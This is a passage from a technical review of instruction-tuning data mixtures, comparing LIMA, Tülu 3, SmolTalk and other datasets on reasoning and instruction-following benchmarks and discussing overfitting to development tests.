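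A correlation with length would not by itself show that the judge is biased, since longer responses to open-ended requests are often more helpful. Wang and colleagues doubted that GPT-4's judgments merely reflected the number of distinct words. Their human ratings provide some independent evidence. Eighteen researchers and students judged responses to 332 requests, marking a response as acceptable if it answered the request, had no significant errors and did not repeat itself. GPT-4 had given the 7B Tülu model a higher win rate than the 65B model trained on the human mixture (48.6% against 43.4%), but the human raters found the 65B model's responses acceptable more often. The smaller model had presumably learned a style that GPT-4 rated highly and that hid some mistakes.

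Human ratings mostly matched both the AlpacaEval results and the benchmarks on which models were better, so the conflict is limited. The two scales also measure different things, because a response can be acceptable and still less appealing than a longer one.

AlpacaEval is also not purely a test of unseen tasks. Of its 805 requests, 188 come from Open Assistant's evaluation set, so nearly a quarter of the test closely resembles the Open Assistant training data. This overlap can't explain most of the Open Assistant model's lead over Dolly. Even if the Open Assistant model had won on all 188, it would have needed to win about 45% of the remaining 617 to reach its overall score, compared with Dolly's overall score of 13.7%.

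### LIMA and LIMIT

LIMA (2023), short for "less is more for alignment", argued that a model trained on only 1,000 human-written examples could become a good general-purpose assistant. The researchers trained a model on long, careful answers selected from sites such as Stack Exchange, Reddit and wikiHow, along with examples they wrote themselves. Their proposed explanation, the "superficial alignment hypothesis", is that the base model already has the knowledge and needs only a few good examples to learn the style.

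Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *LIMIT*, tested whether this holds on benchmarks as well as with judges. They trained two base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on LIMA's data and on two larger datasets of 56,000 to 59,000 examples with mostly short answers. They scored the models on 34 benchmarks and then had GPT-4 choose between two responses to each of LIMA's 300 test prompts.

The two kinds of test again gave conflicting results. The LIMA-trained models beat their base models on the benchmarks but did worse than the models trained on the larger datasets. GPT-4 nevertheless preferred the LIMA-trained 30B model to its counterpart trained on a larger dataset 61% of the time. LIMA's test prompts favour a model trained on LIMA, but GPT-4 still preferred the LIMA-trained models when Jha and colleagues used prompts from one of the larger datasets.

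Dataset size mattered little on the benchmarks. The 7B model did as well when trained on a random 5,000 examples as on all 59,300, and the 30B model did as well on 1,000 as on all 56,200. Jha and colleagues then added these small samples to LIMA's 1,000 examples, and benchmark scores came very close to those from the full datasets. GPT-4 preferred the 7B model trained on the combined data to the LIMA-only model 65% of the time, but preferred the 30B equivalent only 47% of the time. With 300 prompts, 47% is hard to distinguish from a tie.

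So mixtures of 2,000 to 6,000 examples did well on both kinds of test, better than the dilution in Wang and colleagues' human mixture would suggest. This may be because LIMA's examples, which average about 750 tokens each, made up half of the smaller mixture and a sixth of the larger one. But Jha and colleagues trained each model only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

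The datasets in this experiment differ more clearly in whether their answers are short and factual or long and explanatory than in who wrote them. Authorship cannot explain the contrast, because people also wrote the requests in the larger dataset for the 7B model, which consists of Dolly and crowdworkers' conversations with an AI assistant, and LIMA itself includes a few items from Super-NaturalInstructions. The difference in answers may also be why Dolly did so much worse than Open Assistant on AlpacaEval, although people wrote both.

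*Demystifying Instruction Mixing for Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports the reverse experiment, in which task data were added to a general dataset. It started with 20,000 examples from Alpaca and added 20,000 from P3, the prompt collection behind T0. The Alpaca data are synthetic, so the experiment tests the effect of task data on chat, not the value of human writing. GPT-4 rated responses to 1,180 requests on eight qualities, using a scale from 0 to 100.

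| Training data for LLaMA-2 13B | Average rating | Logical correctness | Insightfulness | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 64.0 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 61.0 |
| P3 | 47.8 | 49.4 | 32.0 | 61.1 |
| Alpaca and P3 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 48.0 | 61.0 |

Adding P3 lowered the average rating by 3 points, and by 2.4 for a 7B model. Logical correctness hardly changed, while insightfulness fell by 7 points. This is roughly what one would expect if the task data made responses shorter and plainer but no less accurate, though Wang, Li and colleagues relied only on GPT-4's ratings. The benchmark average did not improve. Scores rose on some individual tests, including by 3.3 points on MMLU, but the combined model still scored slightly below the untuned base model on that test.

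### Human-written against synthetic data

The human-plus-GPT mixture scored higher than the human mixture on four of the five tests in the first table, including by 21.5 points on AlpacaEval and 10.9 on HumanEval, and 0.9 points lower on MMLU. Human raters also saw a large improvement from the GPT data, which led Wang and colleagues to suggest that the datasets written by people were lacking in some way.

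The synthetic datasets included some of the best and some of the worst of the twelve, so synthetic data are not better in general. Much depended on the model that wrote them. Self-Instruct, for example, came from GPT-3 before any instruction tuning, and training on it lowered the MMLU score from 42.3 to 30.4. The comparison also changes several things at once, because the added datasets brought in code, many more examples and longer responses, and ShareGPT's requests came from people.

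One can separate these factors by changing only the requests and keeping the source of the responses fixed. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) did this in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They took about 450,000 requests that people had typed into chatbots from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations, discarded the original responses, and had newer models write new ones.

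The comparison was with Magpie, a family of datasets in which a model writes the requests as well as the responses. An instruction-tuned model received only the text that normally comes before a user's request and generated a request as the continuation. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on equal numbers of examples from each source and tested it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations in which GPT-4 rates the responses from 1 to 10.

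| Model that wrote the responses | Examples | Requests from people | Requests from a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 49,052 | 6.20 | 5.61 |
| Gemma-2-27B-IT | 200,000 | 6.50 | 5.82 |

Models trained on requests from people scored 0.6 to 0.7 points higher, several times the variation between repeated tests of the same model. The selection may have been uneven, because Ma and colleagues matched the dataset sizes by having a model rate their examples and keeping only the best, about one in nine in the first row. But the advantage does not seem to depend on this. The complete, unfiltered set with Gemma's responses scored 6.40, compared with Magpie's 5.82, although it was also more than twice as large.

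The source of the responses matters more than the source of the requests. When Ma and colleagues trained a model on the original LMSYS responses, using the best one where a request had several, it scored 4.15. Training the same model on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct's responses to the same requests raised the score to 6.82. This gain of about 2.7 points is roughly four times the gain from using human-written requests.

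These results support having people supply the requests and a strong model answer them. They don't show whether the requests improve reasoning, because MT-Bench again measures how GPT-4 rates conversational answers. The benchmark may also suit the training data unusually well, since the research group LMSYS released both the chat collection and MT-Bench.

The advantage also did not hold for every base model. Ma and colleagues compared their data with the strongest Magpie dataset on four base models, this time without matching the size or the response model. Their data produced clearly higher scores on three, but on OLMo-2 13B their best version scored 6.49 and Magpie scored 6.85. They attribute this to Magpie's multi-turn conversations, because their own examples stop after one exchange and their OLMo model lost its lead only in the second turn. That can't be the whole explanation, because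 the same single-exchange data beat Magpie in the second turn on the other three base models.

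## Which parts of a modern mixture improve reasoning, and which improve instruction-following?

The mixtures of 2023 mostly pooled existing datasets. Developers now tend to decide first which skills a model should have, then look for data that teach each one and generate what they can't find. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) documents one such mixture in unusual detail. This successor to the Tülu mixture of Wang and colleagues has 939,344 prompts with responses.

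| Category | Examples | Share | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 35.6% | Problems generated for Tülu 3, OpenMathInstruct 2, NuminaMath |
| Coding | 142,275 | 15.1% | Evol CodeAlpaca, problems generated for Tülu 3 |
| General | 116,872 | 12.4% | WildChat, No Robots, Open Assistant |
| Safety | 110,983 | 11.8% | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that resemble them |
| Knowledge | 104,982 | 11.2% | Flan, scientific papers, tables |
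| Multilingual | 100,000 | 10.6% | Aya |
| Precise instruction-following | 29,980 | 3.2% | Requests generated for Tülu 3 |

The older datasets now make up a small part of the mixture, with Flan supplying about 10% of the examples and No Robots and Open Assistant together supplying 1.8%. Most of the general requests come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Lambert and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations, all answered by GPT-4. Ma and colleagues' results favour this combination of requests from people and answers from a strong model.

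Lambert and colleagues generated about 30% of the examples by giving GPT-4o a "persona", a short description of an imaginary person such as "a machine learning researcher focused on neural networks", and having it write a problem to suit that person. Using about 250,000 personas kept GPT-4o from repeating the same few problems. In the examples for precise instruction-following, each request contains a condition that a program can check, such as an exact number of paragraphs. These conditions come from the 25 types defined in IFEval.

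### What the Tülu 3 ablations found

Lambert and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on the whole mixture and, separately, on four versions that each lacked one kind of data. AlpacaEval 2 is a newer version of AlpacaEval that corrects for response length. The safety score is an average over six tests.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
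|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole mixture | 76.2 | 31.5 | 67.9 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| Without mathematics data | 64.1 | 23.5 | 68.9 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 |
| Without persona data | 76.8 | 30.1 | 68.3 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
| Without WildChat | 75.8 | 31.8 | 65.6 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 |
| Without safety data | 76.9 | 32.6 | 68.3 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 |

Each kind of data mainly affects the skill that Lambert and colleagues chose it for. The mathematics data, which make up more than a third of the mixture, added 12 points on GSM8K and 8 on MATH, but the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a broad test of logical deduction, was slightly higher without them. Calling these examples "reasoning data" is misleading if it suggests that they also improve other kinds of reasoning.

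The persona data make up about two-thirds of the mathematics examples, but removing them lowered the MATH score by only 1.4 points. Lambert and colleagues write that the GSM8K score also fell, but in their results it rose from 76.2 to 76.8. The 114,000 mathematics examples from public datasets were apparently enough for nearly all of the gain. Some of these resemble the test questions because they come from OpenMathInstruct 2, which was generated from the training splits of GSM8K and MATH.

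Persona data matter far more for IFEval, where the score falls by 19 points without them. The drop probably comes from losing 29,980 requests with checkable conditions, which make up only 3% of the mixture. These conditions are of the same types as IFEval's, so the model is being trained on the test task. The result shows that a model can learn to meet 25 types of condition from a modest amount of data, but not that it will meet types it wasn't trained on.

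The table also suggests that "instruction-following" covers at least two abilities that depend on different data: meeting mechanical conditions (IFEval) and writing answers that a judge prefers (AlpacaEval 2). Removing the persona data cut the IFEval score and slightly raised the AlpacaEval 2 score, while removing WildChat lowered AlpacaEval 2 by 4.9 points and IFEval by only 2.7.

Five training runs on the whole mixture, which differed only in their random seed, had averages between 59.8 and 60.1 over all twelve development benchmarks. Each removal lowered the average by 1.2 to 2.1 points, much more than the variation between those runs, even allowing for the whole-mixture scores coming from the best of the five. Lambert and colleagues don't report the spread for single benchmarks, so differences of about a point in the table may be due to chance. The 70-billion-parameter model varied more,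 from 70.0 to 72.6 over three runs.

These ablations have two larger limitations. First, Lambert and colleagues chose the data to improve scores on these same benchmarks. They found the best mixture for each skill separately, combined these mixtures, and then added and removed datasets to improve whichever skills lagged. We should therefore expect removing a component to hurt its target benchmark. Second, they didn't test the mixture without Flan, No Robots or Open Assistant, so we can't tell from the ablations whether the older task collections and human-written answers still contribute anything.

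When Lambert and colleagues trained on 5% to 100% of the mixture, the average score was highest with all of it, and GSM8K improved considerably as they added data. Jha and colleagues, by contrast, found that a few thousand examples could match a full dataset on benchmarks. Their older datasets contained mostly short answers, which may have left less to learn from additional examples.

Some factors outside the mixture affected scores more than anything in it. Training on the same data gave a MATH score of 49.4 with the Qwen 2.5 7B base model and 31.5 with Llama, a difference more than twice the effect of all the mathematics data. Preference training then raised the Llama model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.4 to 33.5 and its IFEval score from 72.8 to 81.1.

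### Other mixtures, and other kinds of reasoning

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, compared the Tülu 3 mixture with SmolTalk, a mixture of about 1.04 million examples that Hugging Face built for small chat models. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to label the examples by task and quality. Mathematics and coding make up 51% of Tülu 3 and 36% of SmolTalk. Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice make up about 10% of Tülu 3 and 30% of SmolTalk. About 5% of Tülu 3's conversations go beyond one exchange, compared with 70% of SmolTalk's.

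They used the labels to build a third mixture, TuluTalk, from the better examples in both. It has 808,000 examples, 14% fewer than Tülu 3.

| Training data for Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard | IFEval | HumanEval | Average of 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 50.6 | 6.0 | 46.5 | 12.5 | 34.8 | 41.7 |
| Tülu 3 | 74.4 | 12.3 | 39.1 | 74.1 | 58.5 | 50.3 |
| SmolTalk | 74.8 | 10.4 | 45.5 | 74.5 | 54.5 | 51.4 |
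| TuluTalk | 74.8 | 12.0 | 43.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 51.6 |

The three mixtures are very different, but models trained on them score similarly on GSM8K and IFEval. A developer who includes a reasonable amount of data for both maths and instruction-following seems able to vary the rest of the mixture quite freely. On BIG-Bench Hard, all three tuned models scored lower than the base model. Lambert and colleagues got 67.9 from the same base model and data by having the model write out its reasoning, so the low scores probably reflect the test format more than the model's ability.

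TuluTalk beat the better of its two sources by 0.24 points on average, no more than the variation between Lambert and colleagues' training runs. This small advantage may still be real, because TuluTalk came first with all five base models that Djuhera and colleagues tried, by 0.2 to 0.5 points each time. The practical benefit is getting the same result from fewer examples.

Preliminary experiments by Djuhera and colleagues show that filtering for quality can lower instruction-following scores. They kept only the highest-rated examples from samples of about 100,000 each from Tülu 3 and SmolTalk. The model trained on the filtered data scored 64.4 on IFEval, compared with 66.0 for the unfiltered Tülu 3 sample and 65.7 for the unfiltered SmolTalk sample. The filter had reduced the proportion of information-seeking requests to 12%, from 25% in Tülu 3 and 20% in SmolTalk. Restoring about 3,000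 examples of the kinds that had become scarce raised GSM8K by 2.8 points and HumanEval by 2.5. Djuhera and colleagues hoped that this would also improve instruction-following, but IFEval fell further to 63.9, although it rose by 3.3 points for a smaller model.

Training on one domain at a time tests more directly which data improve reasoning. ZTE's NebulaL0 team did this in *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), training separate copies of the base version of Qwen3-8B on 100,000 mathematics examples, 100,000 coding examples and 150,000 examples of other text. They trained another copy on a mixture of 44,000 mathematics, 17,000 coding and 89,000 other examples. AIME is a difficult American school mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems. All the models answered without a separate reasoning stage.

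| Training data | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | ZebraLogic | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90.3 | 42.5 | 26.3 | 20.4 | 76.5 |
| Code | 87.0 | 33.3 | 22.8 | 23.4 | 79.1 |
| Other text | 91.0 | 31.7 | 63.9 | 22.8 | 75.8 |
| Mixture | 88.6 | 44.2 | 61.5 | 23.7 | 77.1 |
| Qwen's own tuned model | 83.4 | 29.2 | 25.6 | 23.7 | 82.6 |

Again, mathematics data helped with competition mathematics and did almost nothing for logic puzzles. Surprisingly, the "other" text matched the mathematics data on MATH-500 and was far ahead on ZebraLogic. The ZTE team attributes this to long, logically organised text teaching a model to sustain a chain of reasoning. They also warn that some of this text may resemble ZebraLogic puzzles, and they haven't measured how much. On AutoLogi, another test of logic, the model trained on other text beat Qwen's by less than a point, so its 38-point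 lead on ZebraLogic seems to come more from practice on similar puzzles than from a general improvement.

### Do reasoning data weaken instruction-following?

The Tülu 3 ablations gave no evidence that reasoning data harms instruction-following, since the IFEval score fell by 2 points when the mathematics data was removed. But Lambert and colleagues trained on sequences of at most 4,096 tokens, while current reasoning models learn from much longer traces, in which a model works through a problem before giving its visible answer.

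*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) reported that, among models of this kind, those that reasoned better often followed instructions less well. It measured this with MathIF, a new benchmark that adds checkable conditions to mathematics problems. Training on long reasoning traces and reinforcement learning for reasoning both tended to reduce instruction-following, especially as responses grew longer. Simple interventions restored some of it but lowered mathematical accuracy.

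The ZTE team reported a similar conflict within ordinary instruction tuning. The model trained on their mixture scores 5.5 points lower on IFEval than Qwen's own tuned model, a gap they call an "alignment tax". This is weak evidence of a conflict, because Qwen's model had different training and the gap may exist only because Qwen taught instruction-following well.

A better comparison comes from their experiments with different selections from a single pool of 257,000 mathematics examples. One rule picked the 100,000 longest. Another picked those with the lowest "instruction-following difficulty", or IFD:

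IFD = (loss on the response given the instruction) / (loss on the response alone)

A low IFD value means that the instruction makes the response much easier to predict. Training on the longest examples gave 38.8 on AIME 2024 and 77.3 on IFEval, while training on the low-IFD examples gave 30.8 and 81.7. So the same quantity of mathematics data can favour either reasoning or instruction-following, depending on which examples the developer keeps.

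Reasoning and instruction-following can improve together, though. In another selection of 100,000 examples, 7% had answers that failed a correctness check. Removing them raised IFEval from 81.2 to 83.4 and AIME 2024 from 28.8 to 32.5. Adding examples written for instruction-following to the ZTE team's mixture brought IFEval back up to 82.3, with what the team describes as a modest drop in the overall average. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and instruction-following together raised the scores of the model trained on the original mixture by 3.9 points on IFEval and 2.6 on MATH-500.

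Versions of their separate reasoning model trained only on mathematics with long traces, with no instruction-following examples, scored between 23 and 32 on IFEval. A version trained on a broader mixture that included 30,000 instruction-following examples scored 66.5, still well below the 85.0 for Qwen's own reasoning model. Without the base model's score for comparison, we can't tell whether training on the traces damaged the model's ability to follow instructions or the model had never been taught to do so.

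Training on reasoning traces might make a model less reliable in general, or only when it writes a trace before answering. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that can distinguish these possibilities. They used Apertus 1.5, a family of fully open Swiss models that can either write a trace or answer directly, as the user chooses.

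They trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter model on 7.4 million conversations, many of them about images and roughly a third with reasoning traces. They trained another copy on the same conversations with the traces deleted, and it always answered directly. The table shows how many points higher or lower the copy trained with traces scored, averaged over three runs. Multi-IF extends IFEval to several turns and languages, and IFBench uses other types of conditions.

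| Benchmark | Model with traces reasons first | Both models answer directly |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +6.6 | +0.8 |
| MATH | +16.2 | +3.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | −9.9 | +2.9 |
| IFEval | −14.0 | −1.2 |
| Multi-IF | −12.4 | −1.1 |
| IFBench | +5.6 | −3.1 |
| Average of 16 text benchmarks | +0.2 | 0.0 |

Most of the harm occurred only when the model reasoned before answering. When both models answered directly, training on traces lowered scores by 1 to 3 points on the three instruction-following tests. Xu and colleagues attribute the large losses mainly to a fault in the traces, about a quarter of which fell into repetition and never finished. A model that never gives an answer can't meet any condition, which is a different failure from solving the problem but ignoring the word limit. The same fault may explain the loss on BIG-Bench Hard, but it doesn't explain the improvement on IFBench.

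Results on MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K that was left out of the average, show how much the form of an answer can matter. The models trained without traces mostly replied with only the final number and scored between 27 and 39. The models trained with traces wrote out their working even when answering directly, and scored 69.9.

To address this, Xu and colleagues used traces only where the model needed them. A version trained without traces attempted each checkable prompt eight times. If any attempt succeeded, the prompt went into the final mixture with a direct answer; otherwise, it got a verified trace. Under this rule, 99% of the instruction-following prompts had no trace, compared with roughly 10% to 40% of the prompts in the mathematics datasets.

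The 8-billion-parameter model then scored 80.2 on IFEval after instruction tuning. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks raised this to 85.8. Online DPO, in which a judge model compares fresh responses from the model in training, worked about as well on its own (86.1), and using both gave 89.6. DPO on a fixed set of responses made no difference. All these scores are for direct answers, so they don't show whether the remedy stopped the endless traces. Xu and colleagues also took some of their training conditions from IFEval, so the scores again partly reflect training on the test task.

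A simpler way to avoid the conflict is to train separate models. Ettinger and colleagues built two sets of instruction-tuning data for Olmo 3. Dolci Think contains long reasoning traces. Dolci Instruct, which includes examples of calling external software, is for a model that answers directly. They judged that everyday requests don't need reasoning traces and that speed matters more for these requests.

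Their strongest reasoning model nevertheless follows instructions well. It scores 68.1% on IFBench, compared with 37.3% for Qwen3 32B, which does about equally well on MATH. On IFEval it leads by only 7 points. These results show that a model can be good at both reasoning and following instructions, but they don't isolate the effect of the instruction-tuning data, because both models had also been through preference training and reinforcement learning.

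### How developers set the shares

If a mixture has K datasets with n₁, …, n_K examples, several common rules are versions of one formula for the probability of drawing the next training example from dataset k:

pₖ = nₖ^α / (n₁^α + … + n_K^α)

An α of 1 gives proportional sampling, 0 gives every dataset an equal share, and ½ gives square-root sampling, which lies between the two. A cap like Wei and colleagues' keeps proportional sampling but counts no dataset as larger than a chosen size.

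The table applies these rules to datasets of 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 examples. The last column shows how often each example in the smallest dataset would appear, on average, in 111,000 draws.

| Rule | Largest | Middle | Smallest | Repeats in the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 90.1% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 1.0 |
| Cap of 10,000 | 47.6% | 47.6% | 4.8% | 5.3 |
| Square root | 70.6% | 22.3% | 7.1% | 7.8 |
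| Equal | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 37.0 |

Purely proportional sampling is often impractical. OpenMathInstruct 2 has about 22 million prompts, 94% of the prompts in the sources that Lambert and colleagues used, and they cut it to 50,000. But raising the share of small datasets means the model sees the same examples repeatedly and may memorise them. When Xu and colleagues added a little instruction data to the last part of Apertus's base training, repeating the data five times improved benchmark scores further but made the model less safe, because it overfitted to a few small sets of refusals.

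These rules do not depend on what the datasets teach. The ZTE team instead set each domain's share in proportion to how much that domain alone had improved benchmark scores, which produced their mixture of 44,000, 17,000 and 89,000 examples. For the reasoning model, they ran small trials with different proportions of mathematics, code and science, and fitted a regression to predict the average gain from the proportions. The regression predicted the largest gain from 60% mathematics, 20% code and 20% science.

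The trials also showed why testing datasets one at a time can mislead. A model trained only on mathematics scored 14.8 on LiveCodeBench, often failing because the test program couldn't find its badly formatted code. Adding some code data largely solved the problem, and the mathematics data then became more valuable. Any such method has the drawback of fitting the mixture to the development benchmarks.

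*SMART* (2024) chooses data without using benchmark scores. It gives more weight to tasks that represent the whole collection well, and less to a task if similar ones are already selected. It then uses the same approach to pick varied examples within each task. The researchers reported better results on the Flan 2022 collection than when tasks were given proportional or equal shares. When the training budget was small, concentrating it on a representative subset of tasks worked better than spreading it over all of them.

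Shin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *DynamixSFT*, adjust the shares during training. At regular intervals, their method takes a trial training step on a batch from each dataset, measures the relative fall in the loss, and undoes the step. A running average of these results, rescaled so that datasets are comparable, gives each dataset a score Qₖ. The new shares are:

pₖ = (1 − γ) · pₖ⁰ exp(βQₖ) / Σⱼ pⱼ⁰ exp(βQⱼ) + γ/K

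Here pₖ⁰ is the proportional share, β controls how strongly the scores count, and γ is the fraction of sampling divided equally among the datasets so that none disappears. Suppose the three datasets above, from largest to smallest, have scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, with β = 4 and γ = 0.3. Their shares change from 90.1%, 9.0% and 0.9% to 40.6%, 32.6% and 26.7%. The score measures how quickly the model is learning to predict a dataset, which may or may not be what makes the model better at other tasks.

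The table gives averages over ten benchmarks for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Sampling method | Tülu 2 mixture | Tülu 3 mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 24.8 | 28.7 |
| Proportional | 26.7 | 31.4 |
| DynamixSFT | 27.7 | 33.1 |

On the Tülu 3 mixture, adaptive sampling raised scores for both reasoning (GSM8K) and instruction-following (IFEval) by 3.2 points over proportional sampling. The three older adaptive methods that Shin and colleagues tested raised the average score by at most 0.3 points.

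Shin and colleagues also report a gain of 2.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter model on the Tülu 2 mixture, but this figure is less reliable. The scores for proportional sampling are identical on all ten benchmarks to those Lambert and colleagues published for their own Tülu 2 model. If Shin and colleagues copied these scores instead of retraining the model, some of the gain could come from other differences in training or testing. In the 1-billion-parameter runs, moving from equal to proportional shares helped more than moving from proportional to adaptive ones.

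## Do the gains carry over to benchmarks the developers did not tune on?

Lambert and colleagues chose the Tülu 3 mixture by its development scores, so those scores are likely to be too high even if no test items got into the training data. One reason is that choosing the highest score favours mixtures that scored well by chance. If a developer tries 20 equally good mixtures, and chance moves each score with a standard deviation of one point, the best score will on average be about 1.9 points too high. With 100 mixtures, it will be about 2.5 points too high.

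The same thing can happen on public leaderboards. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a few companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, and published only the best one. In a simulation, this selection let a weaker family of models outrank a stronger family that had entered a single model.

The other reason is that a mixture can produce a real gain on one particular test by teaching the answer format used in that test or the few kinds of request it contains. Newly written questions in the same style would remove the part of a score that is due to luck, but detecting this narrow gain requires a different test of the same skill.

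### Tülu 3's unseen benchmarks

Lambert and colleagues set aside at least one unseen benchmark for each of the main skills they were training. They used the development benchmarks to make decisions and kept the unseen ones, for which they designed prompts and scoring rules separately, to evaluate the results. They then ran the ablated 8-billion-parameter models on both groups.

| Skill | Benchmark | Whole mixture | Without mathematics data | Without persona data |
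|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH (development) | 31.5 | 23.5 | 30.1 |
| | DeepMind Mathematics (unseen) | 32.3 | 23.3 | 31.8 |
| Instruction-following | IFEval (development) | 72.8 | 70.6 | 53.6 |
| | IFEval-OOD (unseen) | 17.6 | 18.3 | 18.0 |
| Reasoning | BIG-Bench Hard (development) | 67.9 | 68.9 | 68.3 |
| | AGIEval (unseen) | 56.2 | 54.1 | 56.9 |
| Knowledge | MMLU (development) | 62.1 | 62.2 | 62.4 |
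| | GPQA (unseen) | 31.9 | 32.6 | 29.5 |
| Coding | HumanEval (development) | 86.2 | 86.0 | 84.5 |
| | BigCodeBench (unseen) | 11.5 | 8.8 | 10.8 |
| Average | Development | 64.1 | 62.2 | 59.8 |
| | Unseen | 29.9 | 27.4 | 29.4 |

The mathematics data added 8 points on MATH and 9 on DeepMind Mathematics, a set of problems in 56 categories, so the model seems to have improved at mathematics in general and not only at MATH. The persona data added 19 points on IFEval but did not help on IFEval-OOD, where the model scored 18.0 without them and 17.6 with them.

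IFEval-OOD ("out of distribution") has 52 types of condition, none of which are among the 25 types shared by IFEval and the persona requests. For example, one requires an emoji at the end of every sentence, and another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The model learned the 25 types but apparently little that helped with others. Preference training and reinforcement learning later raised the same model's score to 24.3, so IFEval-OOD is not too hard to show progress.

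Of the four components that Lambert and colleagues removed, the persona data had the largest effect on the development average, but they mattered less than the mathematics data on the unseen benchmarks. Removing the persona data lowered the average by 4.3 points on the development benchmarks and 0.5 on the unseen ones, while removing the mathematics data lowered it by 1.9 and 2.5.

Leaving out the mathematics data lowers the score on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, by 2 points. This is only weak evidence that mathematics data help beyond mathematics, because two of AGIEval's eight parts are mathematics tests and could account for the whole drop.

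Other developers' models also did far worse on the new conditions. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the best of the six models that Lambert and colleagues compared, scored 88.0 on IFEval and 34.5 on IFEval-OOD. They concluded that models generally overfit to IFEval. This gap is weaker evidence of overfitting than the ablation, because some of the new conditions are plainly harder than IFEval's, so a model whose developers had never looked at either benchmark might also do worse on them.

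The choice of benchmarks affects which model scores higher. Tülu 3 70B averages 76.2 on the full development suite, compared with 74.1 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, but Llama leads 51.3 to 47.2 on seven unseen benchmarks. Meta may have used some of those seven when it developed Llama, which would make the comparison unfair to Tülu 3. But Llama also leads on IFEval-OOD and HREF, the two benchmarks that Lambert and colleagues had only just created. HREF compares responses to open-ended requests with human-written reference answers, and its judge is a Llama model, so the IFEval-OOD result is less open to bias.

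Even in mathematics, gains from the later stages of training carried over less well than gains from the instruction-tuning data. Preference training and reinforcement learning raised the 70-billion-parameter model's MATH score by 9.3 points but its DeepMind Mathematics score by only 0.1. Lambert and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they increased the amount of preference data, and they suspect that formatting is the main cause. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. Their models kept using LaTeX on DeepMind Mathematics, where it interfered with their reasoning and prevented the scoring program from finding the answer.

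### Can a model learn to follow conditions in general?

The persona result does not show whether models can only learn conditions one type at a time or whether 25 types were too few. Several of the same researchers investigated this the following year in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025). They introduced IFBench, which has 300 requests and 58 types of condition that are not in IFEval. The underlying requests come from real users and are not in WildChat's public release. Models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50%.

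Pyatkin and colleagues also wrote 29 types of condition for training, called IFTrain, none of which appear in either benchmark. They combined these with IFEval's 25 types and used reinforcement learning to train the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, which had already been through preference training. A program rewarded the model for each condition it met.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
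| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 66.4 |

The 19-point gain on IFBench suggests that the benefits of more varied training carry over to new types of condition. The comparison with the persona data isn't exact, because the training method also changed. But variety also helped within the new method. Training on requests with up to five or six conditions worked better than training on requests with at most three, even though IFBench's requests have no more than two.

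This learning can be narrow. In one experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on conditions such as "at most N sentences" with N from 20 to 40, then tested it with N from 1 to 20. It did consistently worse than a model trained on 1 to 20. Training on a wider range that included 1 to 20 worked at least as well as training on 1 to 20 alone.

The 12-point drop on AlpacaEval 2 is substantial. The trained models tended to prioritise meeting the condition over fulfilling the request. For example, it is hard to write a usable tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, and a reward that checks only for repeated words does not depend on whether the recipe is usable.

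The same team wrote both the training and test conditions, and designed the training conditions to give models practice in skills they lacked, such as counting and copying. IFBench may therefore be closer to IFTrain than the separate lists suggest. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, checked this by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on IFTrain and testing it on other kinds of benchmark. They did the same with their own training set, LIFT-Train, in which the model drafts a document and a judge also checks whether it has the required content. The table shows the change in score, in points.

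| Benchmark | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | −0.8 | +0.3 |

Each training set mostly improved scores on its own kind of test. Scores on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which have requests written by people and conditions on content as well as form, hardly changed. Goldstein and colleagues point out that only LIFT-Train raised these scores, but the gains are under one point and are reported without a margin of error.

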